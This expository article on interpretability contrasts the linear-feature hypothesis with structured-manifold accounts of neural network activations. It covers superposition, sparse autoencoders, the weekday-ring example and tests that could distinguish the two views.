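# Linear features or structured functions: two accounts of how neural networks represent data

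## The two accounts of an activation

A neural network handles every input as numbers. A language model, for instance, splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and recomputes those vectors layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. An *activation* is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. Information about the text reaches the later layers only through these vectors, but a single entry in a vector rarely means much on its own, because the same entry may be large for several unrelated subjects. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, therefore try to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few parts, each with a meaning that a person can state, but they disagree about what kind of thing those parts are.

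Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a small network (an MLP) that works on every token separately. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the consequence. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

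$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the two components in each layer. So an activation is a sum of vectors by construction. But these terms follow the wiring of the network, and the output of one component can mix many subjects. Interpretability researchers want a different sum, with one term per meaning, and nobody designed that one.

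Suppose the activation $x$ at the last word of the French sentence *Le musée ferme le mercredi* ("The museum closes on Wednesdays") carries just two pieces of information, "Wednesday" and "French text". On the linear-feature account, $x$ is the sum of a fixed vector for "Wednesday" and another for "French text", each scaled by some amount. On the structured-function account, "Wednesday" is a point on a curve shared by all seven days, and $x$ is that point plus a contribution for "French text".

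### Features as fixed directions

The literature calls the first account the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as an equation:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i a_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } K \text{ of the } z_i \text{ nonzero.}$$

Each $a_i$ is a direction in activation space that is the same for every input. Each $z_i$ is a number that depends on the input and measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The catalogue size $M$ may be much larger than $d$, the number of entries in $x$, while $K$ is small. This last condition is called *sparsity*, and it suits texts because any one text involves few of the features that texts can have. For example, Peng and colleagues use a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which involves tennis, two players, a championship match, England, a decisive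 victory and little else.

For the museum sentence, the equation reduces to $x = z_{\text{Wed}}\,a_{\text{Wed}} + z_{\text{Fr}}\,a_{\text{Fr}}$. If *mercredi* is changed to *jeudi*, $a_{\text{Thu}}$ replaces $a_{\text{Wed}}$ and the French term stays the same. The equation doesn't require $a_{\text{Thu}}$ to be closer to $a_{\text{Wed}}$ than $a_{\text{Sun}}$ is. It lists the days as seven separate features, so any order among them has to be described separately.

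What counts as a *feature* is less settled than the equation suggests. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) count any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model uses it, which is convenient for proofs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had considered the same definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* but set it aside because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They leaned towards "a property for which a large enough network would reliably reserve a neuron", and admitted that this is slightly circular. On either definition, "linear" describes only the step from features to activation. A network may need a highly nonlinear computation to work out that a text is French, but on this account it only has to represent the result along a fixed direction.

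### From word vectors to superposition

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors of a small language model, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if adding one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. The pattern was less reliable than this well-known example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one that covered more kinds of relation.

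The idea of sparsity came from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field rebuilt patches of natural images from a few elements of a large learned dictionary, and the elements resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) collects results from later studies that applied this *sparse coding* to word vectors. In a 2012 study, precision on an interpretability test with human judges rose from 46% for ordinary dense vectors to 92% for sparse ones. In a 2015 study, people picked the word that did not belong in a group, and their accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. Researchers were therefore splitting dense vectors into a few nameable directions a decade before they did so with large language models.

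Elhage and colleagues supplied the missing explanation of how a network could hold more directions than it has dimensions. They generated synthetic feature vectors $z$, with each entry zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed $z$ into a shorter vector, $x = Wz$, and then rebuilt it as $\hat z = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared error, with some features weighted as more important than others. With five features, two dimensions and few zeros in the data, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% zeros, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers also showed that a version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions,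 however sparse the data.

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*, and it causes interference between features. Suppose "Wednesday", "French text" and "tennis" are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a feature's strength is read by taking the dot product of the activation with its arrow. A text with only "Wednesday" at strength 1 gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which makes the result exact. A text with both "Wednesday" and "French text" at strength 1 gives 0.5 for each, half their true strength. The scheme works as long as features are seldom active together. Real activations have many more dimensions than a plane. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so each overlap can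 be small and several features can be active together.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions are needed. Let $m$ be the number of features and $k$ the number active at once. If a decoder may use any procedure to recover the features, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If it must read each feature with a single dot product, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and they prove that nearly that many are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions required in the first case and quadruples them in the second. The gap matters because a network may store features linearly without the next layer being able to pick them out in a single linear step, which was one of the 2022 paper's main reasons to expect linear features.

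All of this shows that superposition can happen and that small networks learn it, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated subjects even when there are no more features than neurons, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

### Some features, or all of them

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes two forms of the claim that networks represent features as directions, which differ in how many features they cover. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported, and more examples have appeared since. Lee and colleagues list directions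 for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude of places. Their best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model's output shifted towards the bridge.

More examples of concepts with directions give little support to the strong form, because the next concept might not have one. Yet plans have relied on the strong form, such as a proposal to check a model's safety by listing all its features and examining each. This proposal fails if the model computes with something that isn't on the list. Smith also distinguishes a third assumption, *monosemanticity*, which is that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. A network might represent an internal counter, like the variable in a program's loop, as a direction, yet nobody would recognise it from the texts that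 activate it.

He also worries about the size of the catalogue. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A method with room for more directions can instead learn one for each of the nine combinations, which gives a longer and worse description. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems a fair reading of its weak form, though Lee and colleagues object that almost no finding could count against the hypothesis in that form.

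### How a sparse autoencoder inverts the equation

If $x$ really is a sparse sum of fixed directions, the practical problem is to find the directions and the numbers when $x$ is all one can see. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a large stock of activations from one place in a model. Its first half, the encoder, computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}).$$

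The encoder computes each entry of $z$, which may have tens of thousands of entries, by taking the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector, adding a learned offset and replacing a negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length 1. The $d_i$ are the SAE's *atoms*, which together form its dictionary. The decoder is the linear-feature equation, and the encoder quickly approximates its inverse. Classical sparse coding instead searches for the best $z$ separately for every input, which is too slow for the amount of data that language models require.

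Training lowers a loss with two terms,

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Counting the nonzero entries would be more direct, but training works by small adjustments, which almost never change the count, so the count can't guide training. Atoms must have length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every $z_i$ and doubling every $d_i$, without making anything sparser. Because the penalty grows with the size of the $z_i$, they come out too small even where a feature is plainly present. Several newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty; it keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each atom and leaves any value above it unchanged.

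For the museum activation, the ideal $z$ has two nonzero entries. The SAE does not label the corresponding atoms, so researchers, or a language model they use, collect the texts on which each atom is most active and look for what those texts have in common. An atom that responds to *mercredi*, *Wednesday* and *Mittwoch* would be labelled "Wednesday".

An SAE returns a sparse sum for any activations, even if the network built them in some other way. Low reconstruction error therefore indicates a usable dictionary but is only modest evidence for the linear-feature account.

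### Features as points on a curve

The structured-function account keeps the sum and changes the terms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give it a precise form, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of features active on this input. Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a *manifold*, a smooth set of few dimensions such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. The fixed function $f_i$ maps a point $m_i$ on the manifold into the space of activations. An active feature's location on $\mathcal{M}_i$ can vary from input to input, whereas in the linear account only its amount can vary.

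The *intrinsic dimension* of such a feature is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. Its *span dimension* is the number of directions needed to contain the whole manifold. A flat circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 2. In this setting, superposition occurs when the span dimensions of all the features add up to more than $d$.

Suppose a network spaces the seven days evenly around a circle, in the plane of two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1. Then $f_{\text{day}}(\theta) = \cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$. With Monday at 0 degrees, each day adds about 51 degrees, Wednesday sits at 103, and the museum activation is

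$$x = (-0.22\,u + 0.97\,v) + z_{\text{Fr}}\,a_{\text{Fr}} .$$

The angle alone determines the first term. The French term has the same form as before, and it shows how the two accounts are related. Let $\mathcal{M}_i$ be a ray, meaning all the non-negative multiples of one direction $a_i$. Each point on the ray is given by a number $z_i \ge 0$, and $f_i(m_i) = z_i a_i$. If every feature is of this kind, the mixture of manifolds is the linear-feature equation. (Strictly, the definition requires bounded manifolds, so each ray has to end somewhere.) Because the linear account is a special case of the structured account, the structured account can always fit activations at least as well, and a good fit is therefore weak evidence for it.

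The linear account can also describe the ring, in two ways. One uses a dictionary of seven atoms, each pointing at one day. Wednesday then takes one atom, and a moment halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday takes two, each at a strength of about 0.55. The other uses $u$ and $v$ as the directions, so Wednesday has the numbers −0.22 and 0.97. If negative numbers are not allowed, $-u$ and $-v$ are added to the dictionary. This covers every point of the ring with two terms, but no one could say what $u$ means, and the two numbers can't vary freely because their squares must add up to 1. Both descriptions reconstruct the points correctly, but the first leaves out the order of the week and the second leaves out the days. The two accounts disagree about which unit a good description should use, and reconstruction alone can't settle that.

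Some of the disagreement is also about the word "linear". Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition of a linear representation had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that two features together give the sum of their vectors and a more intense feature gives a longer vector. Olah cares much more about the second. He argues that most existing methods can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, whereas a failure of adding and scaling would reopen a great many questions. The ring of weekdays meets the second condition if it adds cleanly to the French term and a shorter Wednesday vector means a less intense Wednesday. Olah suggests that one sign of a real multidimensional feature is that "midnight on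 Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), reserves "linear" for the narrower claim that a concept is a direction and its intensity is the length along it. Only this narrower claim separates the linear-feature account from the structured-function account, since both assume that contributions add.

Bhalla and colleagues use their definition because it lets them prove results, without claiming that real networks satisfy it. They call the word "manifold" "partly hope" because researchers have observed only that activations seem to lie on curved, low-dimensional shapes.

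### The structure of the world and the structure of the code

The days of the week form a cycle, but a network's representation of them need not be circular. Klindt and colleagues separate the structure of the world from the structure of the representation with two functions. The first, $g$, turns facts about the world into data. For example, it turns the day of the week and the writer's language into a sentence. The second, $f$, turns the data into an activation. Interpretability studies the combination of the two, which can be simpler than its parts. Adding the pixels of an elephant picture to those of a pink-ball picture gives a blur, so $g$ is far from linear. Yet an image model's activation for a picture of both is close to the sum of its activations for the two separate pictures. In ten further examples, a small sample, the effect was clear in the activations but absent from the pixels.

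Conversely, a simple fact can have a curved representation. Goodfire trained a model to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is a single number, but the activations for different positions formed a curve.

Whether a code looks linear also depends on which variable the analyst chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Those researchers used a linear classifier to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. The classifier was right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looks like a nonlinear code. With the same board and network, the same kind of classifier reached 99% when they used it to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

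A network could, then, store the days of the circular week as seven unrelated directions. Goodfire, using months as its example, attributes the rings that appear anyway to the data. Neighbouring months turn up in similar contexts, and training rewards a network for capturing such regularities compactly. Prieto and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that ordered circles of months can emerge when a network compresses and rebuilds features that are each one-dimensional and linear. In that case, the ring is real and the linear-feature account is also right. They also report a different sort of feature, in which the position along a direction encodes a coordinate or the value of a trigonometric function. The −0.22 along $u$ in the museum sentence would be such a value. It records where in the week the day falls, so doubling it would not make the text more about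 Wednesday.

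## Where the two accounts predict different things

Suppose that every activation for one feature lies on a curved surface that fits inside $k$ dimensions. Then $k$ fixed directions with signed strengths can rebuild every point on the surface exactly, whatever its shape. A supporter of the linear-feature account can therefore describe the surface as $k$ linear features whose strengths happen to vary together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call their multi-dimensional version of superposition the stricter hypothesis, because one can always write a multi-dimensional feature as a sum of one-dimensional ones. The linear account is also a special case of the structured one, so each account contains the other unless something limits which strengths may occur together.

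Good reconstruction therefore can't decide between the two accounts. Bhalla and colleagues point out that any SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, but it may not have organized that geometry usefully. Reconstruction also can't show that one method is better than another. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction of an image model's activations improved whenever they added atoms, activity per input or dimensions per feature. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* mentions the extreme case of a dictionary with a separate atom for every data point, which would reconstruct all the data without explaining it.

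### The circle in numbers

A circle of radius 1 lies in the plane of the perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$. As with the ring of weekdays, these two atoms and two signed numbers rebuild every point with no error. This is the smallest possible dictionary, but it doesn't show that the points lie on a circle, because the same two atoms would rebuild the centre, or a point twice as far out, equally well.

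More atoms work too if all of them may be active. For $n$ evenly spaced atoms $w_i$ of length 1,

$$x = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle x, w_i\rangle\, w_i ,$$

where $\langle x, w_i\rangle$ is the dot product. Such a description is far from unique. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with red, green and blue as three atoms 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at strength 1/3, lands on the same vector as a salmon pink with red at 1 and the other two at 2/3. If at most two colours may be active, every vector has exactly one description with non-negative strengths, at the price that salmon pink is no longer available. The limit on activity makes the decomposition unique, and accurate reconstruction alone would not.

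Now allow only one of the $n$ atoms to be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The worst points lie halfway between two atoms, where

$$\text{squared error} = \sin^2(\pi/n).$$

The error is about 0.19 with 7 atoms, 0.05 with 14 and 0.013 with 28. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error to roughly a quarter but never removes it. Each atom has a readable meaning, such as "around Wednesday", but the dictionary loses the atoms' order. The errors all fall between the atoms, so if a network's activations sit only at the seven days, seven atoms describe them perfectly.

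The four atoms $u$, $v$, $-u$ and $-v$ describe the circle perfectly if two atoms may be active at once. But SAE training penalizes the sum of the strengths, and more atoms lower that sum. The average sum needed for exact rebuilding is 1.27 with 4 atoms, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of these three sizes on a unit circle. The atoms spread around it, each active on its own arc, a pattern researchers call *tiling*. The larger SAEs had slightly lower loss. An SAE can therefore turn one circle into apparently separate features because of its own penalty, whatever the network does with the circle.

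### Independent parts and shorter descriptions

Researchers need observations other than reconstruction error to separate the accounts. One is whether a feature's coordinates vary independently. They don't on the circle, whereas knowing a place's latitude barely helps predict its longitude. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Reducible features favour the linear account, and irreducible ones favour the structured account.

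The choice of texts can make two linear features look like one inseparable feature. In a collection of articles about Italian towns, for example, latitude and longitude would be correlated because Italy runs from north-west to south-east. Engels and colleagues concede that their definitions are purely statistical and that real activations satisfy them only to some degree, so a feature can be inseparable in the data even if the network never uses it as a unit.

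The two accounts can also be compared by which gives the shorter description of a network's activations. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to a set accuracy, including the bits for the dictionary of directions and for the leftover error. If switching directions on in groups (*blocks*) takes fewer bits than switching them on one by one, that supports the structured account. Fel and colleagues found the shortest descriptions of their image model with blocks of two to four directions.

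Code length is better evidence than reconstruction, because it counts the extra numbers that a larger block needs. But a block is a flat subspace, and a filled disc fits into a two-dimensional block as well as a ring does. A shorter code with blocks is therefore evidence for features with several dimensions, but it doesn't show that the points inside a block form a curve. The result also depends on the data. If the data are seven isolated points on a circle, naming one of seven atoms takes 2.8 bits and locates the point exactly, so adding an angle would only lengthen the code. If the points lie all around the circle, the same seven atoms leave errors that take extra bits to correct.

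### Growing the dictionary

On the linear account, a larger dictionary should keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones, because the catalogue of features is fixed. Peng and colleagues derive this prediction mathematically, and about 70% of the features in their SAEs with some 4,000 atoms had matches in every larger SAE they trained. On the structured account, atoms should keep shifting and narrowing as the dictionary grows. For example, if seven atoms tile a circle, adding an eighth changes the spacing from 51 degrees to 45, so almost all of them have to move.

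However, an old atom can seem to persist in a larger dictionary just because the new atoms are closely spaced. With 28 atoms on the circle, any atom from a smaller dictionary lies within 6.4 degrees of a new one. Their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, 1 for identical directions) is then at least 0.99. It is better to compare the inputs that activate each atom. If only one atom is active at a time, each atom in the set of seven covers 51 degrees and each in the set of 28 covers 13, so the new atom responds to at most a quarter of the old one's inputs. Peng and colleagues' theory defines recovery in both ways, by direction and by the inputs on which a feature is active.

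A curved feature can also remain stable as the dictionary grows if its points vary in their distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let this distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as well as the angle, their SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra atoms and did not tile the feature. Real features may be like this, since Engels and colleagues found that the distance from the centre varied in the rings of weekdays they extracted from the language model GPT-2.

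Unstable atoms are also ambiguous evidence. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curves explain why repeated training runs find different atoms, since many tilings of a curve are equally good. But an SAE with an unsuitable sparsity setting may also miss the true linear features, because Peng and colleagues' guarantee assumes a suitable setting. A broad linear feature such as "dog" may also split into breeds as the dictionary grows, which resembles finer tiling. However, the linear account predicts that the broad feature will return alongside the narrow ones in a still larger dictionary, while finer tiling gives no reason for a wide arc to return.

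### Points between the known values

The seven days give only seven points, which lie on many possible curves. The case for a ring is stronger if activations also occur at meaningful positions between the days, as in Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues looked for such activations using phrases such as "very late on Monday". If the intermediate activations follow the arc in the right order, they favour the structured account. If texts produce only seven tight clusters, the linear account describes them at least as simply.

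A position between Monday and Tuesday on the ring may reflect uncertainty about the day rather than a time between the two. When a text leaves open whether something happened on Monday or Tuesday, a network with a separate feature for each day could activate both at half strength. That mixture lies 0.90 from the centre of the ring, compared with 1 for a true midpoint, and ordinary noise could easily hide the difference. A test for in-between times therefore needs wording that names a time, such as "very late on Monday", rather than wording that expresses doubt, such as "Monday or Tuesday".

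Researchers can also create the in-between points by *steering*, which means changing an activation while the network runs. Bhalla and colleagues moved a language model's activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. They take this as evidence that the model uses the curve. The result shows that the activations affect the output, but the smoothness is weak evidence that the model uses the curve. A network's output varies continuously with its activations, so moving gradually between two unrelated directions would also change the output smoothly.

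A longer jump would be more informative. If the days form a ring, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday has an angle between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, so the network should output one of those two days. If the days are seven unrelated directions, Monday and Thursday should tie, and neither day in between should appear. However, this midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre of the ring. A network may rarely produce activations like that, so a confused output there would not count against either account.

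### What later layers compute with

Perhaps the most important question is how the rest of the network uses the ring. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* borrows a line from Wittgenstein to argue that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. A later layer may need only one direction, such as the one pointing midway between Saturday and Sunday. The dot product with that direction is 0.90 for both weekend days, 0.22 for Friday and Monday, and negative for the rest. A layer that only has to recognize weekends can use this dot product alone, so the linear account is right for that purpose even though the days form a ring. Working out which day comes two days after Thursday takes more, because no single dot product identifies all seven days by their place in the cycle.

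Intervening on the ring can test whether later layers compute with it. They do if replacing only the position on the ring changes the answer to the correct new day, and intervening along any single line through the ring does not have the same effect. Engels and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, and included points inside and outside the ring to see whether the answer follows the angle.

A negative result may be misleading, because the network may hold a second copy of the day elsewhere in the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the rest of the activation with its average. A positive result can also be disputed, because a later layer could read the two coordinates with two separate dot products and combine them only afterwards. A defender of linear features could call that a computation on two linear features. The disagreement is then over whether to count two numbers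 that the network always uses together as one feature or two.

### A claim that can fail

All of these tests require a definite claim, and the literature often lacks one. A single counterexample refutes the strong form of the linear hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues list several besides the rings, including small recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some" they had in mind.

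Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. Results vary with each of these. In two language models, for example, the step from a country to its capital was linear, but the step from a company to its chief executive was not, and the difference correlated with how often such pairs occur in the training data. The mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern the last layer, but researchers have found the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

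Their definition has two parts. The first concerns how a representation forms. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ at the chosen layer of the chosen model, and let $y(x)$ be the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if there are a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

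Here $\ell$ measures the error of a reading, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the researcher will tolerate. Under the second part, the network uses the representation if a specified change to $h(x)$ produces the matching change in the output. Neither part implies the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where they rank claims on six levels, from the presence of a feature to a causal explanation of what the network does. A successful linear reading belongs near the bottom of this scale.

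The definition makes claims falsifiable, but it does not determine whether the days are represented as a ring or as seven directions. Suppose $y$ is the name of the day, and $W$ takes the dot product of the activation with each of the seven days on the ring. The correct day scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so choosing the highest score is always right, and the ring counts as linear. If $y$ is instead the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear reading accounts for only two-thirds of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are adjacent on the ring but six apart in number. As with the Othello pieces, the same activations can count as linear or not, depending on which variable one tries to read.

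A feature can also fail the test and still fit the linear-feature equation exactly. For example, a network might store two features in a single dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder with a ReLU can recover two rarely active features almost perfectly from one dimension, whereas any purely linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. Lee and colleagues' definition therefore tests whether a feature is linearly readable, not whether an activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions.

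### Which representations count as the same

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that researchers also seldom state when they count two sets of activations as the same representation. For example, someone could stretch all the activations along one axis and adjust the next layer to compensate, so that the network's outputs don't change. The claims researchers can make depend on whether they count the result as the same representation, so Yao, Li and Liu regard the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

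Yao and colleagues compare three standards for when two representations count as the same. The most permissive allows any reversible linear map, plus a shift, to turn one into the other. A stricter one allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, which preserve angles. The strictest also forbids scaling, so lengths are preserved too. (The "group" in the title is the mathematical name for such a set of permitted changes.) The claim that the weekdays lie in a plane holds under all three standards. The claim that they lie on a circle holds only under the two stricter ones, because stretching can turn a circle into an ellipse. The claim that the circle has radius 1 holds only under the strictest. They see no conflict between rings and linearity, since reversible linear maps turn planes into planes just as they turn lines into lines.

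The members of the family also differ in what they take a feature to be. It may be a displacement, such as the vector from "king" to "queen"; a probe, a vector whose dot product with an activation gives a reading; a term in a sparse sum; or a whole subspace. Displacements and probes are both lists of $d$ numbers, and researchers often compare them by cosine similarity, but they change differently when the axes change. Suppose both are $(1, 1)$, so their cosine similarity is 1, and the first axis is stretched by a factor of 2. The displacement becomes $(2, 1)$, but the probe must become $(0.5, 1)$ to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity falls to 0.8, although the network's computation is unchanged.

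Yao and colleagues therefore ask that any claim about representations specify four things: the permitted changes $G$, the kind of object $M$, the procedure $F$ that finds it, and the property $P$ that the researcher asserts. The procedure must give corresponding answers before and after a permitted change, and the property must not depend on the change. Their example of a claim that does not meet these requirements comes from a well-known study of how language models refuse requests. The study used one vector in two ways. It added the vector to activations, where the vector's length matters, and it removed the vector's direction from activations, where only the direction matters. Both interventions worked, but they concern different kinds of object, so together they do not straightforwardly support the conclusion that there is a single refusal direction.

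Researchers are not entirely free to choose $G$, because some changes are built into the network. An attention module compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In ordinary attention, stretching the keys along one axis and shrinking the queries to match leaves every dot product unchanged but alters the angles between keys. Two sets of weights can therefore compute the same function with different angles. One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are a fact about the network people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that anyone who wants to generalize from those angles should first show that they recur when the network is retrained.

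The choice of $G$ also affects the earlier tests. SAEs and description lengths measure error as ordinary distance, so stretching an axis changes how much each error counts and can change which dictionary scores best. The test for independent parts also depends on $G$, because Engels and colleagues' definition allows only rotations and shifts of the axes. If two independent linear features have directions that meet at 60 degrees, generally no rotation will separate them, so they look like one irreducible feature, even though a skewed pair of axes would separate them completely.

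## Sparse autoencoders on curved data

If a language model stores the day of the week as a position on a ring, an SAE still has to represent that position with fixed directions. Bhalla and colleagues worked out the ways an SAE can do this, then checked which ones trained SAEs use.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

In the tidiest case, a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole manifold, and the same group handles every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call this *subspace capture*. Let $x_m$ be the activation for the point $m$ on a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ with span dimension $k$. An SAE with atoms $d_i$ and strengths $z_i$ captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a set $S^*$ of at most $k$ atoms such that

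$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

For the ring of weekdays, $S^*$ would hold two atoms in the plane of the ring, and their strengths would act as coordinates.

An SAE with more atoms can instead tile the manifold, in two ways. In *shattering*, the atoms' regions hardly overlap, so a point moving around the ring activates one atom for Monday, then another for Tuesday, and so on. In *dilution*, several atoms are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The atoms far outnumber the span dimension, yet no small group of them covers the whole shape. Neuroscientists have found similar codes in the hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires in one part of a room and the set of active cells indicates the animal's location.

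Shattering produces atoms that can be named, such as "Wednesday", while capture produces coordinates that mean little on their own. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretability because it produces neither a compact coordinate system nor a clean set of regions.

### When capture follows from low error

Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which good reconstruction does imply capture. Let $\mu$ be the coherence of the dictionary, meaning the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. The theorem assumes that

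- $\mathcal{M}$ lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, possibly shifted away from the origin;
- some $k$ atoms in the dictionary span exactly that subspace;
- $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$;
- the reconstruction error on $\mathcal{M}$ is at most $\lambda$.

An idealized sparse decoder then captures $\mathcal{M}$ at precision $O(\lambda)$, meaning that the error from the $k$ atoms alone is at most a constant times $\lambda$. The third condition matters most because, if all atoms are nearly perpendicular, those outside the group are poor substitutes for those inside it. Their total strength is therefore of order $\lambda$, and dropping them adds little error. The limit in this condition tightens quickly as the span dimension grows. It is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a sphere and 1/7 for a torus that spans four dimensions.

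The proof's "idealized" decoder keeps the learned dictionary but replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and refits all the strengths after each addition. Unlike an SAE, this search allows negative strengths. With non-negative strengths, it takes at least three atoms in the plane of a circle to reach every point around its centre. But any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. An SAE that covers a centred ring with atoms in the ring's plane therefore breaks the theorem's third condition. The second condition assumes that training places the right $k$ atoms in the dictionary, which the proof doesn't show.

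### Forty-eight known shapes

To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known shapes. They made six variants of each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments). They rescaled all 48 shapes to the same average size, so that none dominated the error, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these data points, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms.

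The capture score measures, for each shape, how much of its true contribution the SAE still rebuilds when all but a few atoms are switched off. The number of atoms kept equals the shape's span dimension. They are chosen one at a time, each for the direction that explains the most remaining variance. The score peaked at about four active atoms. With fewer, atoms served several unrelated shapes at once. With many more, dilution set in, meaning that redundant atoms fired at every point and each became less specific.

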